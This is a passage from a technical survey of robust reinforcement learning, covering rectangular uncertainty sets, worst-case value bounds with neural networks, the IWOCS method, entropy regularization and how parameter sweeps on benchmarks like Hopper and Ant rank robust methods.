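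For s-rectangular uncertainty sets that are closed and convex, Grand-Clément proves that the max-min and min-max returns are equal, so a saddle point exists. The same result holds without convexity for (s,a)-rectangular sets.

### Static and dynamic adversaries

Researchers call an adversary static if it keeps one set of dynamics for the whole run, and dynamic if it can choose again at every step. In the alternating machine, a dynamic adversary can set the failure probability to 0.15 in A and 0.05 in B whenever the machine is in A, and swap the two values whenever it is in B. The two probabilities still sum to 0.2 at every step, but the failure probability in the current state is always 0.15, so the machine's value is 4.255. The rectangular answer is therefore exact for a dynamic adversary but too cautious for a static one.

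Grand-Clément shows that, in general, if the adversary sees the state before choosing, the worst-case return of a stationary policy (one that depends only on the current state) equals its worst-case return over the smallest s-rectangular set containing the original set. If the adversary also sees the action, the same holds for the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set. Treating a set as rectangular thus amounts to giving the adversary more information and more freedom.

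The difference can be large. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, a system has two states and earns a reward of 1 each time it stays in the same state. The adversary chooses the probability of moving to the first state, which must be the same from both states. With a discount factor of 0.9, a static adversary cannot push the return below 4.99, but a dynamic adversary can reduce it to 0 by making the system switch states at every step.

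If the uncertainty set is already rectangular, a dynamic adversary can harm a stationary policy no more than a static adversary can. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) attributes this result to Iyengar and adds that many applications need the static version. The cart of unknown mass is an example, and its uncertainty set is not rectangular because the same mass governs the motion in every state. A rectangular calculation would also cover carts whose mass changes at every step, so its guarantee holds for a constant mass but may be far too pessimistic.

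A policy can also learn from experience against a static adversary. In the two-action example, if $p$ is either 0 or 1 and stays fixed, a policy with memory can toss a coin to choose its first action, see where that action leads, and take the right action from then on. Its worst-case return is 4.29, compared with 2.37 for the best stationary policy. Memory doesn't help against a dynamic adversary, because the action that worked last time may not work next time.

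Zouitine and colleagues propose IWOCS, a method for the static problem. It keeps a list of candidate dynamics, solves an ordinary decision problem for each, and builds a policy from the most pessimistic of the resulting values. It then searches for the dynamics under which this policy performs worst, adds them to the list, and repeats. The values start too high and fall as the list grows, so an unfinished run overstates what a policy can guarantee. Value iteration from a table of zeros instead understates it if stopped early, provided the rewards are never negative. IWOCS also depends on finding the worst dynamics, and its search may miss them for the same reasons a trained adversary may.

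### What is hard without rectangularity

For a general uncertainty set, even finding the worst-case return of a fixed policy is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm always solves it in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Grand-Clément gives a proof adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors. In the proof, a traveller moves between $n$ towns joined by one-way roads and earns 1 at every visit to the home town. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road and tries to keep the traveller away from home. The probabilities on the roads out of each town necessarily add up to 1. The probabilities on the roads into each town are also required to add up to 1, which links the states.

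Under these rules the traveller gets home after at most $n$ steps on average, so the return cannot fall below $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. It reaches this bound only if the roads allow a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Deciding whether such a trip exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, a standard hard problem. A fast method for computing worst-case returns would therefore also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem quickly.

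Researchers have looked for uncertainty sets that are less conservative than rectangular ones but still allow dynamic programming, which means solving the problem by finding a table of values that the update leaves unchanged. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, show that only s-rectangular and (s,a)-rectangular sets allow this if the method must give the correct worst-case return for every choice of rewards, including rewards that depend on the next state.

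Their proof depends on whether one choice of dynamics can be the worst in every state at once. In the alternating machine, no choice can, because the worst choice for A has 0.15 in A, the worst for B has 0.15 in B, and the two values must sum to 0.2.

Dynamic programming also works for some non-rectangular sets when rewards do not depend on the next state. In r-rectangular sets, for example, all the transition probabilities are mixtures of a few shared factors, and the adversary varies each factor independently. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that whenever dynamic programming works for a non-rectangular set in this setting, some rectangular set gives every policy the same worst-case return. The non-rectangular set is therefore no less cautious than that rectangular set, even if one factor affects many states. For instance, if the alternating machine's two failure probabilities were always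 equal instead of adding up to 0.2, the set would still not be rectangular, but both probabilities would reach their worst values together. The true worst case would then be 4.255, the same as the rectangular answer.

The theorem applies to one solution method, and Grand-Clément and colleagues point out that approximation methods and algorithms for particular sets can still be used. A designer can also use a rectangular set that contains the real one and accept a looser bound. This is often the practical choice, because the check on a value table stays valid no matter how the states are linked.

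### What data can add

So far the range from 0.05 to 0.15 has been an assumption. Suppose instead that the operator has watched identical machines for 738 working steps and seen failures in 10% of those steps. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the interval from 0.05 to 0.15 contains the true failure probability with at least 95% confidence. Four times as much data with the same observed rate would halve the width of the interval, which would lower the worst failure probability to 0.125 and raise the guaranteed value from 4.26 to 4.71. The value would be 5.26 if $q$ were known to be 0.10.

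Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2010) do this for a whole decision process in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, the working paper that preceded their 2013 article. They use a record of past behaviour to derive a region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen confidence, such as 95%, and then find the policy with the best worst-case return over that region. The policy achieves at least that return with at least the same confidence. The confidence can be higher because the policy may also achieve that return when the true parameters lie outside the region. For example, a machine that fails with probability 0.03 is outside the range, but its return is above the guaranteed one.

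Every interval has to contain its true probability at the same time. With 1,000 unknown failure probabilities, separate 95% intervals would miss about 50 of them on average. Dividing the permitted error among the 1,000 intervals restores 95% confidence in all of them together, but Hoeffding's inequality then requires 2,120 observations for each probability instead of 738 for the same interval width.

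The guarantee applies only if the true system is in the set. If the machine's true failure probability is 0.20, the value is 3.57, and the certificate of 4.25 does not apply. The confidence level accounts for errors from limited sampling, but not for changes after the data were collected, such as a hotter factory or a worn part.

The guarantee also depends on the shape of the set. Many researchers use a ball around an estimated model, containing all dynamics within a given distance of it. If they measure distance by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, the ball excludes any model that gives positive probability to a transition whose estimated probability is zero. Suppose the operator has never seen a failure and estimates $q=0$. Then the machine never fails in any model in the ball, however large the ball is, and the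 guaranteed value is 10. Total variation distance avoids this problem. For the machine, it is the difference in failure probability, so a ball of radius 0.05 includes $q=0.05$, and the guaranteed value is 6.90.

A related line of research asks how many samples an algorithm needs to find a nearly optimal robust policy. Most of these results concern discounted returns. Among the newest, Lu, Chen and Si (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, treat the long-run average reward per step. They assume a simulator that can draw a next state from any state and action on request, and they need a number of samples of the order of

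$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{A}|\,H^2}{p_{\min}^2\,\epsilon^2}$$

to find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best worst-case average. Here $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability in the simulator, and $H$ measures how much the starting state matters to the total reward. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many samples. If the rarest transition becomes ten times rarer, the bound grows a hundredfold, although only tenfold if the aim is just to estimate the best worst-case average.

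Earlier results of this kind for average reward covered only (s,a)-rectangular sets and made stronger assumptions about how the system moves between states. Lu and colleagues also cover s-rectangular sets. They assume weak communication, which means that some policy can lead from any state to any other, apart from states that the system eventually leaves for good. For Kullback-Leibler balls, they also limit the radius. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so it shows how the required number of samples grows but not how many a particular machine needs.

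In these results, the designer chooses the radius of the ball, and the samples come from the simulator at its centre. More samples bring the policy closer to the best one for that ball, but they provide no evidence that the real machine lies inside it. That evidence can come only from data from the machine or knowledge of how it works.

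## How much of the robust Markov decision process guarantee survives with neural networks?

The value table for the machine that may fail has two entries, so it is quick to check. The cart and pole has infinitely many states, so a neural network has to replace the table. The argument behind the certificate still works, because any bounded function $V$ that satisfies $V(s)\le(T^\pi V)(s)$ at every state is a lower bound on the worst-case return, whether it is a table or a network. But it is hard to compute the right-hand side and to check the inequality at every state.

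| The theory assumes | Deep methods usually | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A rectangular uncertainty set | Use one mass and one friction value for the whole run | A rectangular bound is valid but may be far too low |
| The exact worst dynamics in each update | Search by gradient steps or from a few samples | Values may come out too high |
| Exact updates in every state | Fit a network to targets at visited states | Updates may diverge |
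| An inequality that holds in every state | Measure an average error over visited states | No lower bound follows |

### Searching for the worst dynamics

Zouitine and colleagues note that the MuJoCo tasks in their tests are not rectangular. This alone makes a rectangular bound loose but not false. If the mass stays fixed during a run, one can also check the inequality without rectangularity by treating the mass as a fifth state variable that never changes and requiring the inequality to hold for every combination of state and mass. The critic in M2TD3 has the right form for this check because it takes the mass as an input, but training fits it only to sampled runs.

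An incomplete search for the worst dynamics overestimates a policy's worst-case value. Suppose a working machine has value 5, a broken one has value 0, and the failure probability lies between 0.05 and 0.15. The lowest expected value after one step is $0.85\times5=4.25$. A search that stops at a failure probability of 0.12 gives 4.40.

Duality can reverse the direction of this error by turning the minimum over dynamics into a maximum over a single number. Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*, give such formulas for four kinds of ball around a nominal model $p_0$. For a total variation ball of radius $\rho$, the lowest expected value is

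$$\max_{\tau}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[\min(V(s'),\tau)\big]-\rho\,\big(\tau-\min_s V(s)\big)\Big\}.$$

With a nominal failure probability of 0.10 and a radius of 0.05, $\tau=5$ gives $4.5-0.25=4.25$, the exact answer. A poor choice such as $\tau=3$ gives 2.55, which is too low but safe. The formula still requires an expectation, which a deep method estimates from samples, and the lowest value of $V$ over all states, which takes another search that can fail to find it.

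Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021) describe their algorithm in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* as provably robust. It learns a model of the dynamics with error bars and computes a pessimistic return, the lowest return under any dynamics within those bars. This is a lower bound on the true return if the error bars contain the true dynamics and the minimum is exact. The implementation approximates the minimum using neural networks trained by gradient descent, so the computed value may lie above it.

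### What a violation costs

Suppose $V$ violates the inequality by at most $e$ at any state. The repair for a failing value table also works for a network. Lowering $V$ everywhere by $k$ lowers the left side of the inequality by $k$ but the right side by only $\gamma k$, so the function passes once $(1-\gamma)k\ge e$. The guaranteed return from the starting state is then

$$V(s_0)-\frac{e}{1-\gamma}.$$

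With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation of $e$ lowers the guaranteed return by $100e$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so a violation of 0.1 lowers the guarantee by 10, and a violation of 1 leaves no useful guarantee.

This factor reflects how wrong a network's value estimates can be. Suppose the run continues after the pole falls, with a reward of 0 forever, so the true value of a fallen pole is 0. A critic that values it at 100 violates the inequality by only $100-0.99\times100=1$, so a one-step error of 1 can accompany an error of 100 in the value.

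Training usually lowers the average squared error at visited states, which can hide such a mistake. If a critic is off by 1 at one sampled state in 10,000 and exact at the others, its root-mean-square error is only 0.01. But an adversary that can steer the cart into that state can still reduce the return to almost nothing.

On a continuous state space, samples alone cannot establish $e$. A limit on how fast the violation can change would help, but it would still take a very large number of samples. Scale the cart's four state variables to run from 0 to 1, and suppose that shifting each of them by at most $d$ changes the violation by at most $10d$. To ensure that the violation at any state is at most 0.01 above that at a nearby sample, every state must be within 0.001 of a sample on each axis. This takes 500 samples per axis, or 62.5 billion in all. Even then, the guaranteed return would fall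 by 1, and the calculation would require the exact worst dynamics at each sample.

### When the updates diverge

Robust value iteration converges because each update shrinks the largest gap between any two tables of values. Fitting a function to the updated values by least squares controls the average squared gap instead. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* that an update followed by a fit may shrink neither the largest gap nor the average squared gap.

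A problem with two states shows how this happens. There are no rewards, so every return is 0. The nominal model moves to either state with probability one half, and the adversary may choose any other probability. The approximation has one adjustable number, $w$. It gives the first state the value $w$ and the second the value $2w$, so $w=0$ makes both values exactly right.

The weight $w$ starts at $-1$, and the discount factor is 0.99. The adversary always moves to the second state, whose value is lower, so the target for both states is $0.99\times(-2)=-1.98$. The least-squares fit, with both states weighted equally, is $w=-1.188$. Each further update multiplies $w$ by 1.188, so $w$ is about −31 after 20 updates. Without the adversary, the same procedure multiplies $w$ by 0.891 each time and converges to 0.

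One known condition prevents this. The set must contain a nominal model such that no dynamics in the set make any transition $1/\gamma$ or more times as likely as the nominal model does. With a discount factor of 0.99, a transition's probability can be at most about 1% above its nominal value. The machine's failure probability ranges from 0.05 to 0.15, so it fails the condition whichever value is nominal. Li and colleagues add that for some common balls the condition can fail at any discount factor. Training could instead minimize the squared violation, but that objective is not convex, so gradient descent may stop at a poor solution.

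### Convergence proofs from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers prove that an algorithm reaches a nearly optimal robust policy under stated assumptions, but these proofs do not certify the policy that training returns.

Li and colleagues come closest to bridging the two. They start from a finite list of simulators, such as carts with different masses, and let the adversary choose how to mix them in each state. They approximate values by a weighted sum of fixed features. With on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ samples, the estimate of a policy's worst-case value is, with high probability, within $\epsilon$ of the true value at every state, apart from the error that the features introduce. Subtracting $\epsilon$ and a bound on the feature error from the estimate would give a lower bound on the worst-case value that holds with high probability. In practice, users usually don't know how large the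 feature error could be.

The guarantee also depends on the list of simulators. Li and colleagues suggest covering a continuous range of parameters with a finite set of values, but a cart of mass 5 is generally not a mixture of carts of mass 1 and 9. The mixture would pick one of the two carts' next positions at random, while the cart of mass 5 would move to a position between them. Extending the guarantee to intermediate masses therefore needs a separate argument.

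Huang and colleagues use methods much closer to current deep learning. Their critic is a ReLU network, and diffusion models, which turn random noise into samples, represent both the dynamics and the policy. They bound how far the final policy's worst-case return can fall short of the best possible. The proof assumes rectangular sets, very smooth dynamics and recorded data that cover the states the policy visits. It also assumes that the probability density of moving from any state to any other in one step is at least some positive minimum. A cart on a track violates this last assumption because it can't cross the track in one step. The proof bounds the critic's average error over the states that the policy visits under the nominal dynamics, but a certificate needs the largest error $e$.

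In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) bound the regret of a learner that starts without data or a model. Regret is the total amount by which the learner's policies fall short of the best robust policy during training. The bound depends on a measure of complexity called the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension, so a user would need to know this dimension to calculate the bound for a particular network. Even then, the bound would apply to training as a whole, and the guaranteed return of the last policy would need a separate calculation.

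*Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda, 2026) extends the theory to differential equations, since machines move in continuous time. Its algorithm, like the double-loop method for linear games, brings the adversary close to its best response before each policy update. The error shrinks by a constant factor per update with exact gradients, and the method needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ samples with sampled gradients.

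These results rely on gradient dominance, which means that if no small change can improve a policy, it is close to the best policy overall. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) presents counterexamples to a version of this property for general robust Markov decision processes. Veeravalli and colleagues instead derive separate conditions for the policy and the adversary from smoothness assumptions, and they limit how much the dynamics may change between adversary updates. They tested their method on linear-quadratic control problems with neural networks in the dynamics, where its policies performed better in the worst case than those found by algorithms designed for discrete time.

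Other papers' proofs do not cover the neural networks. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves convergence for finite problems with safety constraints, but assumes that the worst-case value of a policy is available. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) treats function approximation as a way to handle larger problems and gives no convergence proof for the full algorithm. Such a proof would have to control the interaction among errors from the networks, the sampled targets and the numerical search for the worst dynamics.

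### IWOCS

IWOCS avoids robust updates by solving an ordinary problem for each set of dynamics on its list, $p_0,\dots,p_i$. It combines the best attainable returns $Q^*_{p_j}(s,a)$ into

$$Q_i(s,a)=\min_{j\le i}Q^*_{p_j}(s,a).$$

The policy takes the action with the highest $Q_i$. IWOCS adds new worst-case dynamics to the list until the policy's return under them is within a tolerance of the return predicted by $Q_i$.

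The machine from the previous section illustrates the steps. Its failure probability can be as high as 0.15 in the slow mode and 0.30 in the fast mode.

| Failure probabilities added (slow, fast) | $Q_i$ for slow | $Q_i$ for fast | Mode chosen | Its worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.10 | 6.12 | 6.32 | Fast | 3.24 |
| 0.10, 0.30 | 5.26 | 4.52 | Slow | 4.26 |
| 0.15, 0.30 | 4.26 | 3.88 | Slow | 4.26 |

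In the last row, the prediction equals the worst-case return, and IWOCS stops with the correct policy and value.

This success depended on luck, because the fast mode's failure probability has no effect on the return of a policy that uses only the slow mode. The last search could equally have returned 0.15 and 0.10, which would have left $Q_i$ for the slow mode at 5.26, about 24% above the true worst case. The next search could then find the same dynamics again, and IWOCS would make no further progress. The policy would still be right in this case, but its predicted return would be too high.

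Zouitine and colleagues prove that the values $Q_i$ never rise from one round to the next and therefore converge, but they state that the limit need not be the robust value. Their rule for choosing the next dynamics is a heuristic. On a small grid world with 25 possible wind strengths, all of which they could try, IWOCS found the worst case after two rounds and matched robust value iteration.

The deep version adds more approximations. It uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, to train a policy and a critic for each entry in the list. SAC also rewards randomness, and the size of that reward changes during training, so Zouitine and colleagues train an extra critic on the task reward alone to keep the values comparable.

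A critic trained at one mass may be unreliable in states that arise only at another. To detect this, the method trains a separate model for each mass to predict the next state, and ignores a critic wherever that mass's model predicts poorly. If no critic is left, the robot uses a policy trained with domain randomization. This is sensible, but $Q_i$ is then no longer a minimum over the whole list, so the proof that it can only fall does not apply.

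The search for the worst dynamics uses CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that tries batches of parameter values and moves towards the most damaging ones. Like a trained adversary, it can miss the worst case. In ten runs on a task where a simulated humanoid has to stand up, four met the stopping rule after one round. Zouitine and colleagues think that a few of the others converged to a suboptimal saddle point.

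### Does regularization already make a policy robust?

Regularization means adding a penalty to the training objective, often one that discourages the policy from always choosing the same action. Many standard algorithms already do this, so it would be convenient if it also provided a worst-case guarantee. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, prove that it does for errors in the reward. Suppose the rewards in state $s$ may be wrong by a vector of length at most $\alpha$. The policy's worst-case value function is then the largest $v$ for which

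$$v(s)\le(T^\pi_{0}v)(s)-\alpha\,\lVert\pi_s\rVert\quad\text{for every state }s,$$

where $T^\pi_0$ is the ordinary update under the nominal model and $\lVert\pi_s\rVert$ is the length of the vector of action probabilities. With four actions, this length is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and 0.5 for one that chooses uniformly at random.

Uncertain dynamics require a further penalty, $\beta\gamma\lVert v\rVert\lVert\pi_s\rVert$, where $\beta$ is the radius of the ball of transition probabilities. This term contains the value function $v$, so an ordinary penalty on the policy does not include it. With this penalty, Derman and colleagues evaluated a policy on a 25-square grid world in 0.02 seconds, compared with 54.8 seconds for the standard robust method, and got the same values.

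The convergence proof covers only balls with a radius less than $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|})$, which is about 0.001 for 100 states and a discount factor of 0.99. A second condition, needed so that raising $v$ never lowers its update, amounts to requiring that the radius not exceed the smallest transition probability in the nominal model. If any transition is impossible in that model, the permitted radius is zero.

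SAC uses a different regularizer, the policy's entropy, which measures how random its actions are. Rewarding entropy is the same, apart from a constant, as penalizing the policy's divergence from uniformly random actions. For that penalty, Derman and colleagues derive a set of rewards that depends on the policy itself. Suppose a policy with four actions takes one 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. With a penalty weight of 1, the reward for the common action can fall by at most 1.36, and the reward for each rare action must rise by at least 3.22. A designer listing plausible reward errors would be unlikely to arrive at this set.

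*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) shows that for any set of rewards, there is a training reward for which entropy regularization gives the policy that is robust to that set. That training reward is the logarithm of the robust policy's action probabilities, so finding it requires solving the robust problem first.

The claim about dynamics comes from Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*. Let $J_{\text{ent}}$ be the return plus the policy's entropy over a run of $T$ steps. For positive rewards, they state that

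$$\min_{\tilde p\in\tilde{\mathcal{P}}(\pi)}J_{\text{ent}}(\pi,\tilde p,r)\;\ge\;\exp\!\big(J_{\text{ent}}(\pi,p,\bar r)+\log T\big),\qquad \bar r=\tfrac1T\log r+\mathcal{H}[s'\mid s,a],$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the next state. The set $\tilde{\mathcal{P}}(\pi)$ contains the dynamics whose divergence from the training dynamics $p$, averaged over the policy's own runs, is at most $\epsilon$. For each step, the divergence is the logarithm of the ratio $p/\tilde p$ summed over all actions and next states.

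A user can't choose the range of cart masses this theorem covers. The set of dynamics it covers depends on the policy, which isn't known until training ends, and the set's size follows from the entropies of the policy and the dynamics. The user controls only the weight on entropy. The theorem also requires training on $\bar r$ instead of the real reward $r$, and Eysenbach and Levine stress that the policy is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on. The theorem excludes deterministic simulators such as the cart's because their next state has no finite entropy.

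Eysenbach and Levine's formulas also give a nonzero divergence even when $\tilde p$ equals $p$, because the ratio is then 1 everywhere but its sum over actions and next states is not 1. With four actions and a state between −10 and 10, the divergence is $\ln(4\times20)=4.38$ per step. They set $\epsilon$ equal to the entropy of the policy plus that of the next state, which is only about 1.59 per step for the 97% policy and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The training dynamics therefore lie outside the set, and the theorem, read literally, does not cover them.

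The experiments are better evidence that entropy helps. In one, a simulated robot inserted a peg into a hole, and Eysenbach and Levine used CMA-ES to find the worst place to move the hole within a given distance. Policies trained with and without the entropy bonus both succeeded almost every time when the shift was small. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the policy trained with the bonus still worked, and both failed at larger shifts. The policy trained with the bonus learned many routes to the hole, while the other always took the same one. In a separate pushing task, only the largest entropy weight they tried made the policy robust to large disturbances, so a designer can't assume that the default setting in an algorithm such as SAC is enough.

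## How is robustness to changed dynamics measured?

Training a neural policy doesn't produce a lower bound on its return, so researchers measure robustness by testing. The usual test for changed dynamics is a parameter sweep. The researcher freezes the trained policy and varies a simulator parameter, such as mass or friction, running the policy several times at each value and recording the returns.

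Researchers have to choose which parameters to vary, the range and step size for each, and how many runs to make at each value. Training also depends on chance, so they repeat it with several random seeds and test each resulting policy across the chosen parameter values. They then reduce thousands of returns to one number, usually the mean or minimum over all tested models.

The result even depends on whether researchers average scores across seeds before or after taking the worst case. Suppose one seed produces a policy that scores 100 on a light cart and 500 on a heavy one, and another seed produces the reverse. Each policy has a worst score of 100, but averaging their scores on each cart first gives a worst score of 300. The 100 is more relevant because an operator runs a single policy.

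### RARL's mass and friction tests

Pinto and colleagues trained their policies at the simulator's standard mass and friction, then changed one of the two at test time. They varied the pole's mass, normally 4.89, in the pole-and-cart task. For HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, they varied the torso's mass, normally 6.36, 3.53 and 3.53 respectively, and varied the friction in a separate sweep. They plotted the average return and its standard deviation at each value. RARL's returns held up better than those of ordinary training in both the mass and friction sweeps.

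RARL's adversary only applies forces, so the sweeps tested whether practice against forces also helps with changed mass and friction.

Changing one parameter at a time can miss a bad combination, such as a heavy robot on a slippery floor. Pinto and colleagues therefore varied mass and friction together on Hopper and HalfCheetah and plotted the results as heatmaps with one cell per pair of values. RARL had the higher return in most cells, but a method can do that and still have the lower minimum return.

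Some later researchers reuse these parameters so that they can't pick ones that favor their own method. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this reason for varying torso mass and friction on Hopper. It uses five seeds and 20 runs per policy, and reports mean returns with 95% confidence intervals.

### A standard grid

The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (RRLS) of Zouitine and colleagues specifies in advance up to three parameters to vary in each task and a range for each. For Hopper, these are friction from 0.1 to 3.0, torso mass from 0.1 to 3.0 and thigh mass from 0.1 to 4.0. Each point on a uniform grid over the ranges defines one model, whose parameters stay constant during a run.

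Zouitine and colleagues compared five methods on five tasks, each with ranges for three parameters. They trained each method with ten seeds and ran each resulting policy five times on every model in a grid of parameter values. If each parameter takes ten values, the grid has 1,000 models, and testing one policy takes 5,000 runs. At up to 1,000 steps per run, that can reach five million simulated steps, as many as were used to train the policy.

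All five methods build on the same algorithm, TD3. Returns differ greatly in size between tasks, so the researchers rescale a method's score $v$ to

$$\frac{v-v_{\text{TD3}}}{|v_{\text{M2TD3}}-v_{\text{TD3}}|},$$

where $v_{\text{TD3}}$ is the score of ordinary training at the reference values and $v_{\text{M2TD3}}$ is the score of M2TD3, which searches for the worst parameters during training. Ordinary training always scores 0 on this scale, and M2TD3 scores 1 wherever it improves on ordinary training. The table shows means over the five tasks with their standard deviations.

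| Method | Worst case over the grid | Average over the grid |
|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 ± 1.01 | 1.00 ± 0.59 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 ± 1.16 | 1.68 ± 0.72 |
| RARL | 0.33 ± 0.73 | −0.30 ± 0.71 |
| Ordinary training (TD3) | 0.00 ± 0.60 | 0.00 ± 0.68 |
| Adversary that alters actions | −0.58 ± 0.45 | −0.58 ± 0.15 |

M2TD3 has the best worst-case score and domain randomization has the best average, as their objectives would suggest. More surprisingly, domain randomization also beats RARL in the worst case on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, though RARL is ahead on Ant and HumanoidStandup. RARL's average return is lower than that of ordinary training. On HalfCheetah it is 207, compared with 2,351 for ordinary training and 6,170 for domain randomization.

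Domain randomization and M2TD3 have an advantage in this test because they train on the same ranges that the sweep covers. The noisy version of action-robust training, in the last row, trains only on the reference model with disturbed commands, never with a different mass or friction. The results still make domain randomization a serious competitor, since it needs no adversary or search.

The standard deviations are too large to support a firm ranking of the methods. M2TD3's worst-case lead over domain randomization is 0.48, less than half of either method's standard deviation. On HumanoidStandup, M2TD3's standard deviation is 3.32.

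A normalized score of 1 also doesn't mean that a policy works well in the worst case. On Hopper, M2TD3 has a worst-case return of 274 and an average return of 1,193 over the same grid. Domain randomization has a worst-case return of 245 and an average of 1,688. M2TD3's worst-case return is 29 points higher, which is well within the variation between seeds, and its average is 495 points lower.

### A second table with the same ranges

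The paper on IWOCS, by Zouitine and colleagues, tests the same parameter ranges. It covers eleven cases: five tasks with both two and three uncertain parameters, and the pole and cart with two. The average scores come from 100 models for two parameters and 1,000 for three. The normalization is the same as in RRLS, but the worst-case results differ:

| Method | RRLS | IWOCS paper |
|---|---|---|
| IWOCS | not tested | 1.88 |
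| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| RARL | 0.33 | about 0 |

RARL's overall score of zero hides large differences between tasks. It scores 0.88 on both versions of HumanoidStandup and about −1.3 on both versions of Ant. RRLS uses the same three-parameter ranges for Ant, but RARL scores +0.44 there. The underlying algorithm may explain much of this gap. RRLS builds RARL on TD3, while the IWOCS paper copies its RARL results from the M2TD3 study, which built RARL on the older DDPG.

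M2TD3's results also differ between evaluations. In RRLS, its average return is higher than that of ordinary training on all five tasks. In the IWOCS paper, it is lower in three of the eleven cases, including Ant and Hopper with three parameters.

IWOCS's mean score of 1.88 is high largely because of Hopper, where it scores 6.34 with two uncertain parameters and 4.64 with three. Without those two cases, its mean falls to 1.08, barely above M2TD3's. IWOCS beats M2TD3 in six of the eleven cases.

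Some of IWOCS's gain on Hopper comes from its underlying algorithm, SAC. Zouitine and colleagues also tested ordinary SAC trained only at the reference values. Its worst-case returns on Hopper were 14 and 5.8 in the paper's units, compared with 5.33 and 2.84 for M2TD3. SAC would therefore have scored more than 2 on the normalized scale in both cases, without any worst-case training. IWOCS still more than doubled SAC's returns, so SAC accounts for only part of the improvement. On most other tasks, SAC did much worse than M2TD3.

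The spreads in the two papers are not directly comparable either. RRLS gives standard deviations, while the IWOCS paper labels the spreads of its raw worst-case scores as standard errors. With ten seeds, the standard error is about a third of the standard deviation.

### How the design of a sweep changes the ranking

Normalizing scores by the gap between M2TD3 and ordinary training gives the most weight to tasks on which M2TD3 improved least. In RRLS, that gap on HumanoidStandup is 7,324 points, only 11% of ordinary training's score, so variation between seeds produces very large spreads in the normalized scores.

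Some researchers avoid this problem by using ranks. *RE-SAC* (2026), for example, ranks four algorithms within each combination of task and parameter, then averages the ranks. No single task can dominate the average, but a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

A third option is the percentage of performance lost relative to the undisturbed task. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) reports that its method lost 37.9% of its performance under an adversarial change to the dynamics, while two competing methods lost 73.6% and 84.0%. This measure can favor a policy that was already poor on the undisturbed task. For example, a policy whose return falls from 100 to 90 loses 10%, while one whose return falls from 500 to 300 loses 40% but still has the higher return.

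**Range.** Hopper's reference torso mass is 3.53, but both papers test masses only up to 3.0. Ordinary training therefore uses a torso heavier than any in the test, which makes it a weak baseline on this task. Other ranges are very wide. One of Ant's front legs has a reference mass of 0.04 but can weigh up to 3.0, 75 times as much. A worst-case score over such a range may depend on a robot that is unlikely in practice. Zouitine and colleagues suspect that IWOCS does badly on Ant because nearly weightless parts make the robot's movements chaotic.

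The worst-case parameters listed in the IWOCS paper all fall on a regular grid with ten values per parameter, which starts at the lower limit and stops one step short of the upper limit. For HalfCheetah with two parameters, friction can go up to 4.0, but the highest grid value is 3.61. The search returned 3.61 as the worst friction in all ten seeds. If the scoring grid has the same layout, it leaves out the top of the range, where returns may be lowest.

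A grid with equal steps is also coarse near zero. Hopper's friction nearly quadruples between the first two values, 0.1 and 0.39, but rises by only 12% between the last two. The mass of Ant's leg rises from 0.01 to 0.309 in one step. A policy could fail between these values without affecting its score. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) makes the same point about training on a finite set of models, since the worst case may lie between them.

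A fixed number of training steps favours methods that learn quickly. In the RRLS experiments on Walker, ordinary training and domain randomization improved early, while RARL settled only towards the end of its five million steps. A longer or shorter run might have changed RARL's ranking.

Researchers also have to decide which steps to count. The IWOCS paper limits training to four or five million steps, like the methods it is compared with, but this total excludes the runs IWOCS uses to search for the worst parameters. With the published settings, each round tries 600 sets of parameters at each of ten values of an internal threshold, for a total of 6,000 runs. If every run lasted 1,000 steps, one round would use six million steps, more than the training budget. The whole procedure took about twice as much computing time as ordinary SAC.

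RRLS takes its parameter ranges from the M2TD3 study and runs M2TD3 with its original code, which may give M2TD3 an advantage over methods tuned on other tasks or ranges. IWOCS sets its internal threshold by comparing worst-case returns over the same ranges used in the final test. Neither choice is improper, but a fairer test of how well a method generalizes would use tasks and ranges that were not used to design it.

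### Newer sweeps

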